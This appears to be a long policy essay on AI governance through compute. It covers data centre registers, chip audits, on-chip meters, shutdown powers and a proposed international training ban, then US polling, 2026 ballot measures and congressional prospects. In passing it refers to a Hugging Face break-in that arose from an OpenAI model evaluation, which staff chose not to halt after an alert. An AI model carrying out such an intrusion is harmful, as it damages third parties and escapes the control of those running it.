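- It is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer.
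- It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure and report computing power.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people than chips, which have to be physically moved. Anyone can use a published method, and someone who steals one copy of a model's weights can make thousands more.

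Later research supports the argument most strongly for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. To track every new AI chip, governments would have to monitor only a handful of factories.

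Finding the existing chips is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified buildings holding only 15% of the total. It searched only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips may have no known owner.

Koopmanschap and Barten also looked at how well satellites can find data centres. In one test, software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while a small site's equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. This is a single test on public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that someone could hide even a 100-megawatt site.

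Data centres as large as today's frontier AI campuses can be detected, but smaller ones are much harder to find. The case for using data centres to enforce rules on AI also weakens every year, as better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### Oversight without a limit on numbers

None of these properties depends on limiting the number of data centres. A regulator needs to know where the chips are and who uses them, and needs the right to enter the buildings. A construction freeze provides none of this, and companies could continue training unmonitored in their existing buildings. However, a duty to register can apply to each new building as it opens.

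Starting early matters a lot. If the chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year and governments track every new chip from today, the tracked share of all chips is

1 − 1/3.3ᵗ

after t years, or 70% after one year and 91% after two. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, whatever their share. They are right that someone also has to find the old ones. But if tracking starts a year late, there are 3.3 times as many old ones to find. A freeze would stop that number from growing too, but registration does it without stopping construction.

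Inspecting large sites would not cost much. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 71,000 H100s, worth roughly $2.2 billion at 2025 prices. Ten inspectors at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year, about 0.1% of the chips' value.

### Registers, customer checks and reports

A register of large clusters would record each one's location, owner, operator and main tenants, and how many chips of each type it contains. The main decision is the minimum size of cluster to include. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report very large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that chip holders report their computation to a national agency and an international one.

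| Rule or proposal | Clusters covered | Size in H100s | Approximate power | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, with fast networking | 101,000 | 140 MW | Reporting |
| Aguirre | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Licence |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 MW | Monitored facility |

The 2023 threshold was too high, because the 50-megawatt site considered earlier could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run without appearing on the register. A threshold of around 1,000 H100s seems sensible for a domestic register, since filling in a form takes the operator little effort. More demanding duties could begin at a higher threshold.

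A register goes out of date when chips move. One remedy is to check a chip's location by timing how long it takes to reply to a trusted server, which sends a coded question that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering behind such ideas, cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

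Cloud companies can check the customers who rent their chips, much as banks check people who open accounts. They would ask who owns and runs the customer's business and what the computing is for. These checks differ from the customer checks in the previous section, which apply to users of a finished model.

The companies can also watch for large training runs without reading anyone's code. They already count chip-hours for billing, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million H100-hours. If providers had to issue a warning at a tenth of that, a customer using 10,000 H100s would trigger one after 29 days. This works only if providers share their totals, because a customer can rent from several of them. Developers that own their chips would have to report directly.

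Security standards should apply partly to the data centre building. Locks, staff vetting and limits on outgoing traffic protect every tenant's model weights, and they cost less to include during construction than to add later. The chips' own protections can't replace these measures. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the security features in Nvidia's H100 separate cloud customers from each other but don't protect the chip from someone with physical access to it.

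Reports on training runs need independent checks. Ansari points out that American, European and British rules have all relied on compute figures that the companies supply themselves. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but learns nothing about the work.

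Random checks can be surprisingly effective. Suppose 5% of a site's chips are working on something undeclared and each challenge gives a clear result. An auditor who tests 100 chips misses all of the undeclared ones with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If the undeclared share is only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 tests to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. The auditor has to choose which chips to test from a complete list, which is another reason to build the register first.

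### Hardware that helps verify a claim

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute, a different list from the 20 tools for controlling running models. The summary table lists eight of the hardware mechanisms as deployable as of April 2026, four of them only in part.

| Deployable now | Deployable now only in part |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Software that recognises training, if the operator cooperates |
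| Physical inspection of sites | Power monitoring, for spotting large computing sites |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Tracking chips, through trade data |
| Export controls on chips | Licensing, where developers report their own compute |

Elsewhere in the survey, Ansari counts monitoring chip factories as deployable now, which would bring the total to nine. These ratings are one author's judgement of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may secretly be further ahead.

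The four fully deployable mechanisms rely on records, visits and refusals to supply, not on new devices inside chips, so a regulator could use them this year. Ansari judges that cloud records and cut-offs best suit a country policing its own companies, that export controls work between countries, and that physical inspection would be a central part of checking a treaty. Most of the other mechanisms a treaty would rely on are still in research.

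The most important tool is an on-chip meter, which would count the operations a chip performs so that nobody would have to trust the developer's total. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chips' owners can access them through software. A better design would put a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, so meters ordered today would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough to impose such a design until some time between 2032 and 2036. That leaves almost no spare time, so a government that may want meters later should fund the research now.

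Another idea is for developers to prove what they trained. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, and an inspector reruns a few stretches of training to check that they lead from one saved version to the next. Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 690,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. That is affordable, but researchers have yet to produce a method that is both efficient and provably hard to cheat. The reruns would also require a computer that both sides trust.

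Some proposals don't require changing the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would tap the traffic into and out of a cluster and keep a record for later checks. The gateway would help only with declared clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers the electric current that chips draw as a sign of what they are doing. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training hidden inside a declared inference service, which is the case an inspector most needs to catch.

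### Shutting a site down

Some researchers want chips to contain their own off-switches. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip stop it working unless its owner keeps obtaining new licences. Ten thousand of these circuits would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built and tested them.

Shutting down a whole data centre does not require new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as the last resort, because an operator can cut power to every chip from a single point even when other checks leave doubt. The order has to go to the operator, because data centres have backup generators and could keep running if the electricity company cut them off. Somebody then has to check that the operator complied.

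Shutting down a whole data centre would disrupt every other tenant, so a law should let officials stop the dangerous job first, then suspend the customer, then disconnect the site from the internet, and cut the power only if all that fails. I think operators should practise these steps, because deciding to act may be the hard part. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in when the June alert came, but decided not to.

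A shutdown also can't recall weights that someone has already copied to another site, so it is most useful against a model still confined to one site.

### Permits in return for oversight

A developer who needs a permit has a reason to agree to conditions. A government could approve a large data centre if the operator agrees to:

1. Enter the site in the register and report changes to its chips.
2. Meter the power of each hall and keep usage records.
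3. Check the identity of large customers.
4. Meet a security standard.
5. Admit inspectors and leave room for monitoring equipment.
6. Practise an emergency shutdown.

Most of these conditions cost little compared with the chips, so they give a developer much less reason to move to another state than a ban would. New York could attach them when it resumes issuing permits, if state law allows it. The state would probably need federal help, since an environmental agency has no experts on training runs.

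Building permits don't cover data centres that are already running. Belfield's idea of making access to advanced chips depend on compliance would cover those sites as soon as their operators wanted to upgrade. An operating licence that the company must renew every year would cover the sites sooner. Permits are best for requiring features that are expensive to add later, such as separate power meters and secure rooms.

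### What an inspector could learn from one site

Suppose an inspector visits a 100-megawatt site that is supposed to hold 71,000 H100s. A developer has rented 50,000 of them for 45 days and says it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold.

The power meter shows that the site drew nearly 100 megawatts throughout, so the chips were probably busy. But Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often such a method raises false alarms. The inspector also can't tell much about the amount of computing from the meter without knowing which chips are installed, because newer ones do more with the same electricity.

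Next the inspector counts the chips and finds 69,000. The importance of the missing 2,000 depends on the rule. At 40% of peak speed, the missing chips would need about four years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so California could treat the gap as a bookkeeping problem. They could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in two weeks, which would be serious under a treaty that banned runs of that size.

The operator's records confirm that the developer rented 54 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the training run used 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the developer reported. At 52%, it would have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. The records are consistent with either case, so the inspector needs the developer's training logs to tell which occurred.

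Software that recognises training runs could help inspectors decide which jobs to investigate, but its results would be a poor basis for a fine. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool the software. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, and 20 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs are training runs. It would flag 19 of the training runs, along with 49 other jobs.

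With this information, the inspector can tell whether the developer's account is plausible, but not what the model can do, whether the work was safety research, whether anyone copied the weights, or whether the developer was also using chips elsewhere. Evaluators inside the company could answer most of those questions, and they would be harder to mislead if they had the inspector's figures.

### An international ban on large training runs

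Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that would use these methods to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
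| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed freely |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

This limit is very strict. The 70-billion-parameter example from earlier would be six times over it, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, about four times. For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

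Existing chips could keep running today's models, but governments would find them through sales records, power data, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to break the ban in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips, which would make it much slower for a country to break the agreement and race ahead, but chose to keep the benefits of existing AI.

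A construction freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them train any model they like on the chips they already have. The agreement lets them use their chips, but not to train a large new model. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the agreement's measures, and these caps could still limit construction indirectly.

No limit on construction could enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 100-megawatt site could perform that much computation in under ten hours, and the world's stock of AI chips could do it in about two minutes. To tell whether a company is complying, someone has to check what the chips are doing.

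Better methods would soon undermine the ban, however. If efficiency triples every year, the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP model needs less than 10²² FLOP after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without asking. The agreement therefore restricts research into better methods as well. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but think it unavoidable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. I find this the hardest part to believe in, because a researcher with an idea is far easier to hide than a data centre.

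The draft also assumes that running existing models is safe enough. Its authors say that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more intrusive. The 2026 break-ins were not catastrophes, but they happened while models were running. An agreement signed today would need firmer rules on use than the November 2025 draft.

There is no consensus on the limit. Of the four proposals with a fixed ban that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with transparency measures. A domestic register would be a reasonable first step and worth having even if no treaty followed.

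### Objections

Developers may be able to spread training over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find and inspect than one large campus.

The chip supply chain may also disperse. Ansari cites one analyst who finds that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs, and a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the next few years. If it does, governments will find it harder to withhold chips or have meters built into them. A country could still inspect data centres on its territory, whoever made their chips.

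Customers would lose some privacy. Many rent from cloud companies that compete with them and would not want those companies studying their work. A register of chips could also help a corrupt government punish an opponent. Regulators can reduce the intrusion by collecting chip-hours instead of code and by examining only the largest customers. But Ansari is right that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and enforcing a rule against a determined cheat will require more information than chip-hours.

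Legal authority is uncertain as well. One president created the 2023 reporting rules by order and another ended them the same way, so Congress would have to pass a statute if it wanted companies to plan around them. Conditions on American building permits usually have to relate to a project's local effects, and a town might struggle to show that a requirement to report training runs meets that test. Abroad, countries that import chips will resist any system that lets the US government switch those chips off. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the countries they visit and have no remote control over reactors.

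Masley also argues that limiting construction could make AI harder to govern. He thinks it is lucky for governance that frontier models currently need a few gigantic campuses that give off a lot of heat, because this makes it easier to know where training happens. Pressure to spread the chips across smaller buildings would make training harder to locate. Driving construction abroad would let companies do more beyond the reach of American law, though he isn't sure this would be worse than concentrating so much power in one country.

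Inspection costs support his argument. If developers spread the chips from one 100-megawatt site over 100 one-megawatt sites, and each site needed its own team of ten, inspectors would cost $200 million a year instead of $2 million. Not every limit would lead developers to build sites that small. A site just below the federal bill's 20-megawatt limit is still large enough for satellites to find. A 5-megawatt limit would do more harm because it would encourage developers to build at the size where satellites stop being reliable.

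Oversight can also encourage developers to build smaller sites if it is expensive and applies only to large ones. This is a reason to make registration cheap and set a low threshold for it, so that developers gain little by building small.

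## Judging the political effects of each choice

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided directly whether to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls this the closest AI came to being on the ballot. Politicians who want to limit construction can therefore cite election results, while those who prefer rules on models or deployment can cite only polls. Safety advocates disagree about whether anger at data centres will make those other rules easier or harder to pass.

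### What people think of data centres

Opposition to data centres grew quickly during the year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Quinnipiac's September figure for opposition was 72%, according to Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. In Pennsylvania, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that opposition rose from 68% in February to 74% in July.

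Other polls also found opinion turning against data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports a rise of 12 percentage points in about four months. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that 4% of voters told Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, that they would strongly support a data centre in their area, down from 13% a year earlier. TechRadar's *Most Americans now oppose data centers in some way* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

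| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Building an AI data centre in their community | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centres in their area | 61% |
| Quinnipiac University, Pennsylvania | 9–13 July | 895 registered voters | Building an AI data centre in their community | 74% |
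| Pew | Around the middle of the year | Over 10,500 adults | How comfortable they would be with a new data centre in their area | About 60% uncomfortable |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Building a data centre near their community | 75% |
| Quinnipiac, national | Published 29 September | Voters | A new data centre in their community | 72% |

These questions are all about a nearby site, so they don't measure support for a national moratorium. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports voters' views on construction across the country. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported it and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it.

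Many voters choose a milder option than a halt to construction when pollsters offer one. Morning Consult carried out ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for an advocacy group on 17–19 July with 2,202 registered voters. Given three views, 42% chose the one that accepts data centres but demands disclosure and stronger rules, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. In another question, 57% preferred "clear rules" to a moratorium. That figure is probably too high, because ARI described the rules as bringing transparency, community input and protection against higher bills but listed no such benefits for a moratorium.

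### How much of the opposition is about safety

In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres which of three reasons applied to them, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The danger of AI was not one of the options.

Heatmap let people write down their own reasons. Masley examined the answers and found that very few mentioned anything resembling the worries of AI safety researchers. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centres rather than AI.

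Two other findings support him. Change Research asked half its respondents a question that mentioned AI and the other half a version that described only storing and processing data. Mentioning AI raised opposition only slightly, from 51% to 55%. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose while the share of people who expect AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39%. If fear of AI had caused the rise, that share should have risen too.

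Household bills affect support for data centres. In a January poll by Politico and Public First, 37% supported a local data centre. Nearly a third of these supporters changed their minds when told it would cost local households $5 a month, and only a third still supported it at $50, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. That would leave about 12% of the public in favour. Yet Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that many people care even more about how a data centre would affect life in their community. Paying residents' electricity costs might therefore not be enough to win them over.

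Distrust of large companies is also widespread. In ARI's poll, 80% agreed that technology companies have too much power over communities when negotiating data centres. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) quotes a protester in Philadelphia who said that "unaccountable tech companies" were expanding their computing services to increase surveillance. This distrust concerns who controls AI, and rules on deployment could address it better than a ban on construction.

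The public also wants AI safety rules. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in spring. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Separate majorities oppose local data centres and support regulating AI, and a vote for one position isn't good evidence of support for the other.

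### What voters decided in November

By the Center for AI Safety's tally, 44 of the 45 local measures with complete counts went against data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 out of 41. Other trackers have slightly different totals, but nobody disputes the overall result.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected a measure to slow industrial projects. Thornton and Ford report that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against it. Construction of the town's data centre had begun less than a month after residents learned of the plan.

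These results overstate how many towns would vote this way. More than half the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people are more likely to organise one where opposition is already strong. Ohio had 21 of the successful measures. Many of the measures were also much milder than a ban. National Law Review mentions rules that apply only above 25 megawatts and pauses of 180 days. In Kansas, by contrast, one measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

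The effect on the congressional elections is harder to judge. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the Cato Institute cites an October poll in which under 1% called them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of eleven. These results are compatible, because voters could name several major factors in the exit poll. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) likewise reports that only 16% of respondents named AI as a policy priority in September, although this share had more than doubled since December.

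### Whether a moratorium would replace other rules

Masley suspects that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate AI companies heavily to prevent a catastrophe. A politician who backed a moratorium could then take credit for acting on AI, and voters might think a later law on frontier models unnecessary. Masley says he is very unsure about this.

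If he is right, states that limit construction should be less likely to regulate models afterwards. The table lists the main cases but leaves out rules on ordinary uses of AI.

| State | Statewide construction limit | Law on frontier models | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Permit pause since July 2026 | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Model law |
| California | None | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Model law only |
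| Illinois | None | Yes | Model law only |
| Texas | Permit and grid pauses, from August 2026 | None | Construction limit only |
| Maine | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed | None | Neither in force |
| Ohio | None, but 21 local measures in November 2026 | None | Neither statewide |

New York's legislature has passed both kinds of law, the RAISE Act in June 2025 and a data centre moratorium a year later, so the first didn't use up legislators' interest in AI. However, Masley's claim is about what happens after a construction limit, and New York passed its limit second, so this case doesn't test it.

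Texas restricted data centres first, so it could eventually test Masley's claim, but too little time has passed. Governor Abbott ordered the restrictions himself in August, and the legislature's next regular session doesn't begin until January 2027. If Texas and any states that pass moratoria next year then ignore bills on models, Masley's claim will look much stronger. So far, the states provide almost no evidence either way.

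The positions of individual politicians provide a little more evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders sponsors the federal moratorium and also backs a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned on data centres, and the Center for AI Safety describes him as one of the progressives who favour stronger measures such as a pause in AI development. These politicians probably won't stop after a building ban. Those who joined the cause because it became popular are more likely to stop there, and the Center for AI Safety notes that politicians' positions on data centres have shifted quickly to follow public opinion.

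### Whether it would tie AI safety to one party

A moratorium from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could lead Republicans to treat AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause and oppose later bills on models for that reason. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how one party's actions can determine the other's position. After the Trump administration expanded the government's use of AI, many Democrats in Congress called for a halt to the part run by its DOGE cost-cutting team, while still supporting lawful uses.

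Data centres already divide the parties to some extent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 85% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, compared with 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). In a July poll for Politico, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 2026). *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that attitudes had become more polarised over the previous six months.

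Support for AI regulation seems to be more evenly spread across the parties. Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have helped lead the push for action. Supporters of rules on models could therefore lose Republican support if the public comes to see AI safety as a Democratic issue.

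Still, a construction limit doesn't have to be partisan. The Republican governor of Texas has restricted data centres, New Hampshire's has promised to, and most Republican voters in the September poll opposed a data centre in their area. The federal bill is partisan mainly because of its sponsors and its conditions on subsidies and union jobs. If supporters could find a Republican co-sponsor, a short bill would carry much less of this risk.

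### The disagreement on the left

The AI Now Institute wants a federal moratorium on data centre construction to protect communities from higher bills and pollution. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that a moratorium would probably increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to reduce, and that the left should seek democratic oversight of how AI develops.

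Some early evidence supports the point about wealth. National Law Review reports market commentary suggesting that working data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable. With less new competition, their owners may be able to charge higher rents. A freeze would therefore help companies that built early, unless the law also taxed or regulated what they own.

Labour unions are another source of division because their members build data centres. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* calls data centres a slippery target for this reason and because their effects are local. It suggests politicians could win more votes by blaming AI for rising prices. But it calls a moratorium proposed on those grounds by Representative Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, "crude and likely to backfire".

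### The cost of weak environmental claims

Masley spends much of his time correcting claims about data centres' water and energy use. One of his examples is a widely read article whose headline suggested that a data centre's water use had left its neighbours' taps dry. The article was about the effects of building the data centre, not the water it uses in normal operation.

He thinks safety advocates would lose credibility by repeating such claims. Their warnings about future AI already sound strange to many people, who will be less inclined to believe them if the advocates get simple facts about water wrong. He also worries that people who think of AI as pure waste will refuse to consider that it might be powerful.

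The polls give mixed support to that last worry. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet frequent users were about as likely as everyone else to oppose a local data centre, so finding AI useful evidently doesn't stop many people from opposing one nearby.

Supporters of a moratorium can make their case without weak claims, because noise and local control are good enough reasons for many residents. But this could be awkward within a coalition. Nearly two-thirds of opponents in the March poll chose water use as a reason, so an honest safety advocate would sometimes have to contradict allies.

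### What a coalition could gain

Data centre campaigns have many more voters behind them than a safety movement made up mostly of researchers. In northern Florida, an organiser with Black Voters Matter told the news outlet Capital B that residents almost always bring up utility bills and data centres when he knocks on their doors. The article, which Mother Jones republished, traces opposition to data centres largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data centre and demanded a say in what companies build near them.

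The two causes have many supporters in common. If 61% of Annenberg's respondents oppose local data centres and 68% think there is too little AI regulation, the share who hold both views is at least

61% + 68% − 100% = 29%

and probably more. These people wouldn't need persuading to support a campaign for both.

No Democratic election advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico. The report credits supporters of regulation with turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday issues such as jobs, children's safety and data centres. Tomorrow Together, a group that backs candidates who support regulating both AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money.

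Money from the AI industry also helped candidates who want stricter rules. Public First, a network whose backers include Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of which message worked better, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

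The coalition of residents and safety advocates may not last if companies offer residents what they want and leave safety out. Angela Huffman, who helped campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she doesn't oppose AI or development in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. After the vote, an industry group pledged more transparency, community investment and protection for local power and water supplies. If companies keep such promises, residents could reasonably drop their opposition, and safety advocates would have gained nothing. To prevent this, the advocates would need the coalition to agree on a safety demand before negotiations begin.

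### Power that communities can use now

Residents can block a data centre without waiting for Congress, sometimes even when their opponents spend far more. Mother Jones cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre.

For a town that wants to keep its land or limit noise, this power is valuable in itself, but it has done little to slow AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. The delayed projects equal about 6% of that planned capacity. State laws also often protect projects that already have approval.

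Local caps may make oversight slightly harder. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because of delays at their largest ones. Caps of 25 megawatts, the most common kind in November, would give them another reason to build small. A town also has no practical way to test a model or inspect a company's internal use of it, so it can't easily extend its power over data centre construction to models or deployment.

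### Whether it would push Congress to act

Supporters also hope that a moratorium, or the threat of one, would make AI companies ask Congress for safety laws so that they can resume building. This is plausible for a national freeze, which would cost the companies a great deal. Masley doubts that local opposition has the same effect, because the companies spend little to counter it and usually build elsewhere.

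So far, the political response has mostly addressed residents' complaints. Trump got technology companies and utilities to promise that data centres would pay for their own power. Tom's Hardware reports that he also made them pay an energy dividend to local communities, but neither measure makes AI models safer.

Safety incidents seem to have done more to help safety laws. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face intrusion and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, built more support in Congress than anything else. This is one commentator's judgement, but it makes sense that legislators would respond to a dangerous model by regulating models.

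### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Lau and colleagues also report that they will hold 30 governorships. The president can still veto a bill, and he opposes binding rules on AI. If every Democrat votes for a bill, it still needs:

- 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.
- 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto, if everyone votes.

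That is a quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of House Republicans. A national moratorium is very unlikely to get that many. It might not get every Democrat either, since a Democratic governor vetoed Maine's version.

Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better. He thinks some popular ones could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, though he is less certain about incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The table sorts his suggestions and the two most ambitious proposals by what they would regulate.

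| Measure | Main target | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Models | Votes from both parties |
| Stricter chip export controls | Access to chips | Votes from both parties, or the defence bill |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Models and deployment | Possibly enough votes to override a veto |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Deployment and data centres | Possibly enough votes to override a veto |
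| More money for CAISI | Testing of models | A spending or defence bill |
| Power to block releases and training runs | Models and deployment | No clear route past a veto yet |
| National moratorium | Construction | No clear route past a veto |

Chip controls are furthest along. After records showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Legislators attach other measures to defence bills because presidents find these bills hard to veto.

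Congress can also use powers that don't need the president's signature. Committees can make company staff testify under oath about which models their company is training, how much compute it uses, and whether it has withheld embarrassing safety results. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it opposes. Hearings would be especially useful for rules on models and internal deployment, because regulators know little about what happens inside the companies.

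Some of the remaining obstacles are within Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority. Pallone, who called for a moratorium last summer, is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair. If the committee spent months on a construction bill that was certain to be vetoed, one AI bill would crowd out another, as Masley fears.

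More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress after AI incidents. This makes it easier for the parties to cooperate on model controls.

So at the federal level, rules on models have the best chance of passing, rules on deployment have some chance, and limits on construction have almost none. State governors and legislatures, however, can act without Trump's agreement. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres. Those states could pass construction limits quickly, and could pass laws on AI models in the same session, as long as Congress doesn't override them.

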